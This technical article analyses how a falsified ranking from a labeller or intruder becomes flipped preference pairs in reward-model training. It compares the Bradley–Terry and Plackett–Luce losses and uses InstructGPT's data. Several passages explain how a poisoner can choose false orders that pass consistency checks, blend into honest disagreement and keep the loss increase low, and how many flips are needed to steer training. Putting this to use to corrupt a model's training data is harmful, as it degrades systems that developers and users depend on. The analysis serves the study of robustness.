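# How one corrupted ranking becomes many corrupted training pairs in reward model training

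## Rankings, pairs and the two ways of training on them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers train it on preferences, which people or other models supply by comparing responses. They then use the scores to train a language model to produce responses that score high. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

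A labeller can choose between two responses or rank several from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of k responses gives k(k−1)/2 pairs, each recording which response is better. One ranking of nine therefore gives thirty-six pairs, and the reward model can train on all of them. If a labeller ranks nine responses dishonestly once, whether the training data contains one poisoned label or thirty-six depends on how far the dishonest order departs from the honest one, on the loss function the developer uses, and partly on whether one counts rankings or pairs.

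### From one ranking to many pairs

Rank-breaking means replacing a ranking with some or all of the pairs it implies and training on those pairs. Azari Soufiani and colleagues introduced the technique in 2013 for statistical rank aggregation, years before anyone applied it to language models. For a ranking that puts b first, then a, c and d, *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) lists the six implied pairs: b beats a, c and d; a beats c and d; c beats d. Three items give three pairs, and five give ten. These counts assume that the developer keeps every pair, but some datasets leave pairs out.

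Ranking takes a human labeller more effort than making a single comparison but provides more information, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The extra effort matters less when the labeller is a model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) points out that a vision-language model can rank several outcomes in a single query and does not tire.

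The thirty-six pairs from a ranking of nine depend on one another. Each response appears in eight pairs, and its place in the ranking determines the result of all eight. Ouyang and colleagues describe the comparisons within one labelling task as very correlated. To account for this dependence, a developer can keep the ranking whole and fit a model of entire orderings. Training on pairs and training on whole rankings use different formulas for the probability of what the labeller reported.

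### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model covers pairs. If two responses have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that a labeller prefers the one with score s₁ is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

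The Plackett–Luce model covers whole rankings. It describes the labeller as picking the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, spell this out for four items: the probability of the order a, b, c, d is the probability of choosing a from all four, times that of choosing b from b, c and d, times that of choosing c from c and d. At each step, an item's chance is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores still in play. For k responses, numbered in the order in which the labeller ranked them, the formula is:

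P(ranking) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)) × … × exp(sₖ₋₁) / (exp(sₖ₋₁) + exp(sₖ))

When k = 2, there is only one choice to make, and its probability is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s₁) gives the Bradley–Terry formula, so the two models are the same for two responses. Both models depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes this property for rankings of any length.

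When k is greater than 2, Plackett–Luce still agrees with Bradley–Terry on each implied pair taken alone, and rank-breaking depends on this. Take three responses X, Y and Z, and write x, y and z for the exponentials of their scores. Under Plackett–Luce, X can finish ahead of Y in two ways. Either the labeller picks X first, with probability x/(x+y+z), or the labeller picks Z first and then prefers X to Y, with probability z/(x+y+z) × x/(x+y). These add up to x/(x+y), which is the Bradley–Terry probability for X against Y and doesn't depend on Z. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) states the general result for any pair in a longer ranking.

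### The two losses, and two versions of one of them

Training adjusts the scores to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly they fit the data. Both losses are the negative logarithm of the probability of the reported preference under the scores, so the loss is larger when that probability is lower.

The all-pairs Bradley–Terry loss breaks the ranking completely and adds up one term per implied pair. With the responses again numbered in ranked order, the loss for one ranking is:

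all-pairs loss = sum over all i < j of log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The Plackett–Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability, which has one term per choice:

Plackett–Luce loss = sum over i from 1 to k−1 of [log(exp(sᵢ) + … + exp(sₖ)) − sᵢ]

For a ranking of nine, the all-pairs loss has thirty-six terms and the Plackett–Luce loss has eight.

A developer who trains on many rankings must also decide how much weight to give each one. The pooled version of the all-pairs loss counts every pair equally, so longer rankings weigh more. The averaged version divides each ranking's summed loss by its number of pairs, k(k−1)/2, so every ranking weighs the same. If a dataset has one ranking of four responses and one of nine, pooling gives 42 pairs, and the longer ranking supplies 36 of them, or 86 per cent of the weight. Averaging gives each ranking half the weight. Each pair then carries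 1/6 of its ranking's weight in the ranking of four and 1/36 in the ranking of nine.

If all the rankings have the same length, the two versions of the loss differ only by a constant factor, and the same scores minimise both. A theoretical paper with a fixed k can therefore use the pooled sum without loss of generality, while the loss of Ouyang and colleagues, whose rankings vary in length, includes the factor 1/(k(k−1)/2). The choice matters for counting poison because a dishonest ranking of nine has six times the weight of a dishonest ranking of four in the pooled sum, but the same weight when the factor is included.

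### Why breaking a ranking is legitimate when the labellers are honest

The main theoretical defence of the all-pairs loss, which treats dependent pairs as if they were independent, comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that labellers rank responses according to the Plackett–Luce model with some set of true scores, and that the score is a linear function of fixed, known features of the prompt and response. Under those assumptions, they prove that the all-pairs and Plackett–Luce estimators both converge to the true scores as the number of rankings grows. The Plackett–Luce estimator has the smaller asymptotic variance, so with enough data its estimates are typically closer to the true scores. In practice, a reward model is a neural network whose features change during training, so the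 theorem covers a simplified version of what developers do.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation on sets of 10 to 500 rankings, with either four or nine items per ranking. They drew the features and true parameters at random from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Both estimators approached the true parameters, but the Plackett–Luce estimator had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine items.

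Their error bounds for finite samples point in the other direction, because the bound for Plackett–Luce worsens with the length of the ranking, while the all-pairs bound has no such factor. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their own loose analysis. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) lists this work among several whose guarantees fail to improve, or even worsen, with longer rankings, although longer rankings contain more information. Katkuri and colleagues report that the later analysis obtains guarantees that improve with length under the Plackett–Luce model, but that rank-breaking needed less computation and had better measured performance.

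*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) explains more directly why treating the pairs from one ranking as independent does so little harm. Each pair is a correct Bradley–Terry comparison when taken alone, so breaking a ranking into pairs discards the dependence between them without biasing any of them. The paper shows that the all-pairs estimator sets the scores so that each item's expected position, averaged over the rankings in which it appears, equals its average observed position. With enough honest rankings, the observed averages approach their true values, however strongly the pairs within a ranking depend on one another.

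They also compared the precision of the two methods in a simulation with 200 items and about 5,800 rankings of three to six items each. The average standard deviation of an estimated score was 0.131 for the all-pairs method and 0.124 for full Plackett–Luce. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of rankings, the all-pairs method needs roughly 12 per cent more rankings for the same precision. Calculating the standard deviations took under a second for the all-pairs method and 48 seconds for Plackett–Luce.

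The difference is harder to see with neural networks and real tasks. Katkuri and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm at work, and trained reward models on the same kind of rankings with each loss. In all three of their environments, Plackett–Luce matched or beat the other methods for at least one ranking length. This is a lenient test because the best length for Plackett–Luce is chosen after seeing the results.

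All of these results concern honest data. An honest labeller in the Plackett–Luce model often swaps nearly equal responses but rarely reverses very unequal ones, and the convergence proofs rely on this pattern of errors. A deliberately falsified ranking need not follow it, so the convergence of both methods and the efficiency of Plackett–Luce don't show which loss suffers more from corruption.

### Four responses and an attacker

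In this example, a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, and a partly trained reward model currently scores them 3, 2, 1 and 0. The honest ranking is A, B, C, D, so the model already has the order right. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not measured in an experiment.

| Implied pairs | Score difference | Bradley–Terry probability | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over D | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
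| A over C, B over D | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The six losses add up to 1.242, the pooled all-pairs loss of the honest ranking. Dividing by six gives the averaged loss, 0.207. Under Plackett–Luce, the labeller chooses A from all four with probability 0.644, B from the remaining three with probability 0.665, and C over D with probability 0.731. The whole ranking has a probability of about 31 per cent and a loss of 1.161.

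Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives about 29 per cent instead, because breaking the ranking into pairs discards the dependence between them. Six independent pairs could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only 24 of these correspond to an ordering of four responses. The other forty contain a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The all-pairs calculation assigns some probability to those forty outcomes, while Plackett–Luce assigns all of it to orderings.

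The attacker considered here can reorder rankings but cannot add responses or change the prompts, the existing responses or the training code. This could be a paid labeller who reports a false order, or an intruder with access to the file of finished rankings. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly fixes the list of candidate responses, and its robustness correction ranges over the possible orderings of that list.

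These limits leave the attacker 23 false orders to choose from with four responses, and 362,879 with nine. They also restrict which combinations of false pairs can reach the training data. The pairs implied by any order are consistent with one another, so none of the forty circular patterns can occur, and a developer who searches a single ranking for contradictions will find none. For the same reason, the attacker cannot always reverse one chosen pair without changing others. Swapping the neighbours A and B reverses only that pair, but no order can put D above A and leave the other five pairs unchanged, because ranking A above B and B above D also ranks A above D.

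## How many pairs one corrupted ranking flips in InstructGPT's data

How many pairs a corrupted ranking flips depends on how far it moves the responses and, for the largest changes, on how many responses it contains. InstructGPT is a useful example because the rankings used to train its reward model vary in length and its developers describe the training in detail.

### The rankings and the loss

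Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who rated each response to a prompt from 1 to 7 and then ranked the responses from best to worst. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, of which 26,584 came from users of OpenAI's API and 6,623 were written by the contractors.

The 33,207 prompts would yield 199,242 pairs (33,207 × 6) if each had one ranking of four responses, and 1,195,452 pairs (33,207 × 36) if each had one ranking of nine. The true total depends on the mix of ranking lengths. Ouyang and colleagues put it an order of magnitude above the number of prompts. If that means exactly ten times, there are about 332,000 pairs, or ten per prompt, the number that one ranking of five responses gives.

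Both calculated totals assume no ties. The labelling interface encouraged labellers to tie responses of similar quality, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training, so a ranking of nine responses with one two-way tie gives 35 pairs. An attacker can also add a false pair without flipping an honest one, by ranking C above B when an honest labeller would tie them. The flip counts below exclude ties.

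A ranking with ties is a partial ordering, and the theory that justifies breaking complete rankings into pairs doesn't fully cover it. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, note that weighting every pair from a partial ordering equally can cause an error that persists even with unlimited data. They assume that the data collector decides in advance which comparisons to leave open, whereas InstructGPT's labellers chose their own ties, so the result only suggests that InstructGPT's data could have this problem.

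The loss function for InstructGPT's reward model is:

loss = −1/(k(k−1)/2) × E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here r(x, y) is the model's score for response y to prompt x, y₁ is the response the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other response, σ is the logistic function, and E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset. Since −log σ(z) equals log(1 + exp(−z)), this is the averaged version of the all-pairs Bradley–Terry loss.

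*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) corrects for length differently. It gives each pair a weight of 1/(k−1), so a whole ranking of k items weighs k/2. A ranking of nine then weighs 2.25 times as much as a ranking of four, compared with the same weight under the averaged loss and six times as much under the pooled loss.

### Why the developers kept each prompt's pairs together

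Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training comparisons too closely and predicted new ones less well. They attribute this to repetition, because each response in a shuffled dataset can contribute to as many as k−1 separate updates of the model, or eight for a ranking of nine. The model also overfitted quickly when they trained it for several passes, which repeat the data in a similar way.

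InstructGPT's developers solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a batch. This saved computation, because the model processed each response only once, and it made the model much more accurate on validation data.

Each InstructGPT batch had 64 prompts, and so at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. One pass over 33,207 prompts takes about 519 batches, so a corrupted ranking is used in one of about 519 updates. It supplies 1/64 of the weight in that update, however many responses it ranks. If the developer shuffled the pairs individually instead, the false pairs from a ranking of nine responses could be spread over up to 36 updates.

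Other developers have also found that reward models overfit easily. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models trained on the same data a second time, and attributes this to memorisation.

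In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured this memorisation by training reward models on two datasets of human preferences, leaving different users' data out of each run. For each pair, they compared how well models trained with and without it predicted the person's choice. The models readily predicted choices that followed simple patterns, such as a preference for the longer response, but had to memorise many of the choices that broke those patterns. Accuracy on held-out data was highest after one pass through the training data. By the end of the third pass, it had fallen from 65 to 63 per cent on one dataset and from 72 to 69 per cent on the other.

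A flipped pair often contradicts what the reward model learns from honest pairs, so the model would probably have to memorise it too. Shuffling the pairs should make memorising easier. If an attacker moves the worst of nine responses to the top, that response wins all eight of its pairs when it should lose them. In a shuffled dataset, up to eight separate updates per pass then push its score in the wrong direction, compared with only one if the pairs are grouped.

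This is an inference that none of these works tests. Verhoeven and colleagues did not flip any labels or compare shuffled with grouped pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) states that reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to memorise erroneous patterns, but this doesn't show that grouping helps. It is also unclear how much a memorised error affects other scores, since a model could learn a wrong score for one response and still score new responses sensibly.

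### Counting the flipped pairs

The number of flipped pairs is the Kendall distance between the honest ranking and the corrupted one. It is also the smallest number of neighbour swaps that turns one into the other, because each such swap changes exactly one pair. The counts for the simplest kinds of corruption follow from the definitions:

- Swapping two neighbours flips 1 pair.
- Moving one response d places flips d pairs, one for each response that it passes. Moving D to the top of A, B, C, D gives D, A, B, C and flips D's pairs with A, B and C.
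- Exchanging two responses that are d places apart flips 2d−1 pairs. Each of the d−1 responses between them changes its result against both, and the pair formed by the two exchanged responses flips as well. Exchanging A and D gives D, B, C, A, where only B over C is still honest.
- Reversing the whole ranking flips all k(k−1)/2 pairs.
- Putting the responses in a random order flips half of the pairs on average, since each pair is equally likely to come out either way round.

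For the lengths in InstructGPT's data, the counts are:

| Responses (k) | Implied pairs | Neighbours swapped | Worst moved to top | Best and worst exchanged | Random order, on average | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 7 | 21 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 14 | 28 |
| 9 | 36 | 1 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 36 |

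One dishonest ranking of nine responses can therefore put from one to thirty-six false pairs into the data, and only a full reversal produces all thirty-six. An attacker who wants to promote one bad response needs to flip at most eight pairs.

Moving a single response can flip more pairs in a longer ranking, but those pairs make up a smaller share of the total. Moving the worst response to the top flips k−1 of the k(k−1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/k. That is half of the pairs in a ranking of four responses and 22 per cent in a ranking of nine. InstructGPT's averaged loss therefore gives the false pairs more total weight in the shorter ranking. The pooled loss gives them more total weight in the longer one, which has eight false pairs against three. If each pair is weighted by 1/(k−1), the false pairs have a total weight of 1 at every length.

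In a ranking of eight or nine responses, a careless labeller who orders them at random flips more pairs on average than an attacker who swaps the best and the worst. For nine responses, the number of pairs a random order flips has a standard deviation of about 4.8, so most random orders flip between 13 and 23 pairs.

### Why flips come in bundles

Suppose the attacker's only goal is to put D above A, which is three places higher in the honest ranking, while changing as few other pairs as possible.

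An order that puts D above A can't keep both A above B and B above D, so at least one of those two pairs must flip. For the same reason, at least one of the pairs A–C and C–D must flip. Together with A–D, that makes at least three flipped pairs.

The argument works for any two responses that are d places apart. Each of the d−1 responses between them forces at least one flip, and these flips are all different. With the target pair, that makes at least d flips.

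The attacker can reach this minimum by moving one response past the other. Moving D to the top gives D, A, B, C, and moving A to the bottom gives B, C, D, A. A third order, B, D, A, C, also flips only three pairs. In general, d orders reach the minimum, so the attacker has some choice about which other responses to misrank. Exchanging A and D flips five pairs, two more than the minimum.

With four responses, there are six ways to flip one pair, but only three of them can come from a ranking, and those are the swaps of two neighbouring responses. There are 15 ways to flip two pairs, of which five can come from a ranking, and 20 ways to flip three, of which six can.

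These limits apply to an attacker who has to submit a ranking. Someone who can edit the pairs after the developer splits the ranking can reverse A–D alone, but this creates a cycle that a consistency check can find. Flips that come from a false ranking pass that check, so the developer needs another way to find them, such as asking a second labeller.

### How much honest disagreement can hide

Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent of the time, and that a separate group, who supplied no training data, did so 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent of the time. The training labellers had passed a screening test that included agreement with the researchers' own comparisons, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent.

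If two labellers have a 72.6 per cent chance of agreeing on any given pair, they disagree on 27.4 per cent of pairs, or 1.6 of the six pairs in a ranking of four and 9.9 of the thirty-six in a ranking of nine. Swapping two neighbours flips only one pair, which is fewer than this at every length. In a ranking of nine, even moving the worst response to the top flips only eight pairs, fewer than two honest labellers would disagree on. The same holds for eight responses, with seven flips against 7.7, but not for shorter rankings.

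Counting flips makes some attacks look safer than they are, because honest labellers disagree mostly about responses of similar quality. The example with A, B, C and D shows the difference. Suppose that its scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are the true ones and that honest labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model. Two honest labellers would then agree on 72 per cent of the pairs on average, which happens to be very close to InstructGPT's figure. The expected agreement between a given ranking and an honest labeller's would be:

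| Submitted ranking | Flipped pairs | Expected agreement with an honest labeller |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (honest) | 0 | 82% |
| B, A, C, D (neighbours swapped) | 1 | 74% |
| D, A, B, C (worst moved to top) | 3 | 46% |
| D, B, C, A (best and worst exchanged) | 5 | 26% |
| D, C, B, A (full reversal) | 6 | 18% |

The ranking with A and B swapped agrees with an honest labeller slightly more often than two honest labellers agree with each other, so a developer who got a second opinion would have no reason to suspect it. Moving D to the top produces much lower agreement, but the developer would still need more than one ranking to be confident, because the six results are correlated and an honest labeller will sometimes submit an unusual order.

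Checking the rankings against a trained reward model is not much more precise. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the fifth group with 69.6 per cent. A developer who discarded every ranking that conflicted with the model on a quarter of its pairs would therefore lose many honest ones.

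More recent studies have found even less stable preferences, though on other tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases. A labeller who deliberately swapped two adjacent responses in a ranking could therefore plausibly say that the choice had been close.

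Asking labellers to confirm their own answers may not expose an intruder either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps. The page did not show the two responses side by side, and a confirmation step that showed both might work better. Participants agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, only 56.1 per cent of the time.

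Corrupting close comparisons can still damage a reward model. Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10 per cent at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. At 30 per cent, swapping the pairs with the smallest score margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Because Wu swapped so many labels, and on separate pairs, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of one false ranking. But it suggests that an attacker who swaps neighbouring responses in many rankings could do serious harm while flipping only one pair in each.

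## What the corruption does to the all-pairs Bradley–Terry loss

A flipped pair affects the reward model by changing the training loss. Two corrupted rankings with the same number of flipped pairs can change the loss by different amounts, because the size of the change depends on the scores and because the effects of pairs that share a response can cancel out. The results below follow from the definition of the loss unless they are credited to a named work.

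### Flipping one pair

Suppose an honest labeller prefers response 1 to response 2, and the reward model currently scores them s₁ and s₂. Write d for the difference s₁ − s₂. The honest pair has a loss of log(1 + exp(−d)), and the flipped pair has a loss of log(1 + exp(d)). Since 1 + exp(d) = exp(d) × (1 + exp(−d)), taking logarithms gives:

flipped loss = honest loss + d

The flip therefore raises the loss by exactly the score difference, d. If the model wrongly prefers response 2, d is negative and the flip lowers the loss.

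Training moves each score against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises with that score, so a negative gradient raises the score and a positive one lowers it. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that response 1 beats response 2, the honest pair has a gradient of −(1 − p) on s₁ and 1 − p on s₂. The flipped pair has a gradient of p on s₁ and −p on s₂. Flipping the pair therefore changes the gradient by p + (1 − p) = 1 on s₁ and by −1 on s₂. Because p cancels, the change is the same whatever the current scores are.

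In the example with A, B, C and D scored 3, 2, 1 and 0, the figures are:

| Pair | Score difference | Honest loss | Flipped loss | Honest gradient on the better response | Flipped gradient on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | −0.269 | 0.731 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | −0.119 | 0.881 |
| A and D | 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | −0.047 | 0.953 |

The model already ranks A well above D, so the honest pair's gradient is close to zero. The flipped pair's gradient is about 20 times as large and points in the opposite direction. For A and B, the flipped gradient is only 2.7 times as large as the honest one. In both cases, the signed gradients differ by exactly 1.

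### The same result for model parameters

A real reward model calculates the scores of all responses from shared parameters rather than storing a separate score for each one, so the gradient on those parameters matters in training.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved that a flip shifts this gradient by a constant in one important case. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their theorem covers log-linear models, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. Flipping a pair shifts the gradient by:

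β × (features of the honest winner − features of the honest loser)

Here β is a DPO setting that scales the differences between responses. The current weights don't appear in the formula, so an attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts. The proof uses the same cancellation as above.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the shift is the same difference in features, without the factor β. Zhu and colleagues analyse this setting, where the features come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed and the developer trains only a new last layer.

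The theorem also gives the minimum number of flips an attacker needs to make training end at particular target weights. Training can stop there only if the gradient is zero, so the flips must cancel the gradient of the loss on the uncorrupted data at the target. If every feature vector has length at most 1, two of them differ by at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least G/(2β) flips, where G is the length of the uncorrupted gradient at the target. If the attacker will accept a remaining gradient of length ε, the minimum is (G − ε)/(2β).

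For example, if G is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker must flip at least 500 pairs. In the linear reward model, where β drops out, the same G requires at least 50. Flipping the minimum number doesn't guarantee success, because the available pairs may not shift the gradient in the right direction. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether any set of flips will work is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

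For a neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient on the two scores by exactly 1 and −1. But the effect of each score on the parameters changes as the network trains, so the shift in the parameters is no longer constant. Yang and colleagues give an exact formula for it, which replaces the fixed features with the gradients of the network's outputs at its current parameters. They point out three difficulties with building an attack on this formula:

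- The attacker has to calculate these gradients separately for each training example.
- Cancelling the gradient at the target doesn't make the target the best solution, since a neural network's loss can have many places where the gradient is zero.
- A small remaining gradient doesn't guarantee that training ends near the target.

### Adding up the pairs in a ranking

The loss of a single pair can also be written as log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) minus the winner's score. The first part is the same whichever response wins. Adding up all the pairs in a ranking gives:

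all-pairs loss = C − (sum over responses of wins × score)

Here C depends on the scores but not on the ranking, and a response's wins are the number of responses ranked below it. In the example, C is 15.242. The honest ranking gives response A three wins, response B two, response C one and response D none, so the sum is 3×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 14, and the loss is 15.242 − 14 = 1.242, as before.

The ranking therefore affects the loss only through each response's number of wins. Statisticians have known this property for decades. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) credit Bühlmann and Huber (1963) with the argument that the model must be Bradley–Terry if the wins contain all the information about the scores. In their illustration, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Reversing all three results leaves each item with the same number of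 wins, so it can't change the estimated scores.

The gradient on a response's score follows from the same formula. Each pair that the response wins contributes p − 1, and each pair that it loses contributes p, where p is the model's probability that it wins that pair. The total is:

gradient on a response's score = expected wins − observed wins

If the scores can vary independently, training can stop only when each response's observed number of wins equals the number the model predicts. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits this condition to Fienberg (1979). It is equivalent to Han and Xu's condition on average positions for the all-pairs estimator, because a response's place in a ranking determines its wins.

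Corrupting a ranking changes the observed wins but not the expected wins, which depend only on the scores. A response that moves down by three places loses three wins, so the gradient on its score rises by 3. In general, the shift is exactly the response's displacement, positive if the response moves down and negative if it moves up. When an attacker moves D to the top of the example ranking, the gradients change as follows:

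| Response | Expected wins | Honest wins | Honest gradient | Wins in D, A, B, C | Corrupted gradient | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.564 | 3 | −0.436 | 2 | 0.564 | +1 |
| B | 1.881 | 2 | −0.119 | 1 | 0.881 | +1 |
| C | 1.119 | 1 | 0.119 | 0 | 1.119 | +1 |
| D | 0.436 | 0 | 0.436 | 3 | −2.564 | −3 |

Training on the honest ranking would raise A's score slightly and lower D's, but training on the corrupted ranking raises D's score strongly and lowers the other three.

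The gradient with respect to the parameters is the sum, over responses, of each response's total times the gradient of its score. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) groups the gradient of a summed pairwise loss by response in this way. A corrupted ranking of nine responses therefore shifts the parameter gradient through nine terms, one per response, even if it flips all thirty-six pairs. The term is zero for any response whose rank does not change.

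### How much each reordering raises the loss

The rise in the pooled loss is the sum of the score differences of the flipped pairs. One can also get it by multiplying each response's displacement by its score and adding up the results, counting downward moves as positive. For the example, the two methods agree:

| Submitted ranking | Flipped pairs | Shift on A | Shift on B | Shift on C | Shift on D | Rise in pooled loss |
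|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D (neighbours swapped) | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, D, A, C | 3 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 5 |
| D, A, B, C (worst moved to top) | 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 6 |
| B, C, D, A (best moved to bottom) | 3 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| D, B, C, A (best and worst exchanged) | 5 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| D, C, B, A (full reversal) | 6 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 10 |

When D moves to the top, the three flipped pairs have score differences of 1, 2 and 3, so the loss rises by 6. In the order B, D, A, C, the flipped pairs have differences of 1, 1 and 3, so the loss rises by only 5. An attacker who wants to rank D above A without a conspicuously high loss would prefer this order.

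When A and D change places, four of the five flipped pairs involve B or C, but the gradients for B's and C's scores do not change. B now beats A, which it should lose to, and loses to D, which it should beat, so it still has two wins and the two errors cancel out. The same happens for C. The false pairs still add to the loss, but they directly push only the scores of A and D. In a neural network, changing those two scores could still affect B and C through the shared parameters.

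The absolute shifts sum to 6 for both the exchange and moving D to the top, although the exchange flips two more pairs. They sum to 8 for a full reversal, only a third more than for moving D to the top, although the reversal flips twice as many pairs. Counting flipped pairs would therefore overstate how much stronger the reversal is.

No order raises the loss more than the full reversal does. The all-pairs loss is C minus the sum of wins × score, so it is highest when that sum is lowest. By the rearrangement inequality, the sum is lowest when the highest-scored response has the fewest wins, the second-highest has the second-fewest, and so on. In the example, the sum is 0×3 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 3×0 = 4 for the reversed ranking and 14 for the honest one, so the loss rises by 10.

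This argument assumes that the model's scores are in the honest order. If they aren't, the ranking that raises the loss most is the reverse of the model's own, and some false rankings give a lower loss than the honest one.

### What averaging changes

All the shifts so far apply to the pooled loss. The averaged loss divides them by k(k−1)/2, so the largest possible shift on one response falls from k − 1 to 2/k. The table shows this shift, and also the total shift from a full reversal, again ignoring signs:

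| Responses (k) | Largest shift on one response, pooled | Largest shift on one response, averaged | Total shift from a reversal, pooled | Total shift from a reversal, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.33 | 18 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.22 | 40 | 1.11 |

A ranking of two responses is a single pair. Compared with flipping that pair, reversing a ranking of nine shifts the gradient by 20 times as much in total under the pooled loss, but only about half as much under the averaged loss. The amplification therefore comes from pooling, since a longer corrupted ranking doesn't push the scores harder than a single corrupted pair when every ranking has equal weight.

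Averaging weakens an attack even more when the attack promotes only one response. Moving the worst response to the top produces a total shift of 2(k − 1) under the pooled loss, or 16 for nine responses. Under the averaged loss the total shift is 4/k, which is 2 for a single pair, 1 for a ranking of four and 0.44 for a ranking of nine.

The 1/(k−1) weight from *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* lies between the two. With this weight, the largest shift on any one response is 1 at every ranking length. The total shift from a reversal still grows, from 2 for a pair to 2.67 for four responses and 5 for nine, because a longer ranking shifts more responses.

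Even under pooling, the flipped pairs in a ranking shift the gradient less than the same number of flips spread across unrelated pairs. Each unrelated flip raises the gradient on one response by 1 and lowers it on another by 1, so thirty-six of them produce a total shift of 72. Reversing a ranking of nine also flips thirty-six pairs, but the total shift is only 40. The gradient on the middle response doesn't change at all, because its four false wins and four false losses cancel.

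These totals let us extend the minimum number of flipped pairs to corrupted rankings. In a linear reward model whose feature vectors have length at most 1, a corrupted ranking can shift the parameters' gradient by at most its total shift on the scores. To cancel an honest gradient of length 100 under the averaged loss, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 90 rankings of nine, compared with at least 50 single pairs. Under the pooled loss, cancelling an honest gradient of the same length would take at least three rankings of nine. As before, these are minimums, and the real numbers could be much higher.

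Averaging also reduces the weight of honest rankings, so choosing between averaging and pooling changes the attacker's share of the weight only when the dataset's rankings differ in length. In that case, pooling gives a larger share to an attacker who can choose to corrupt the longer rankings.

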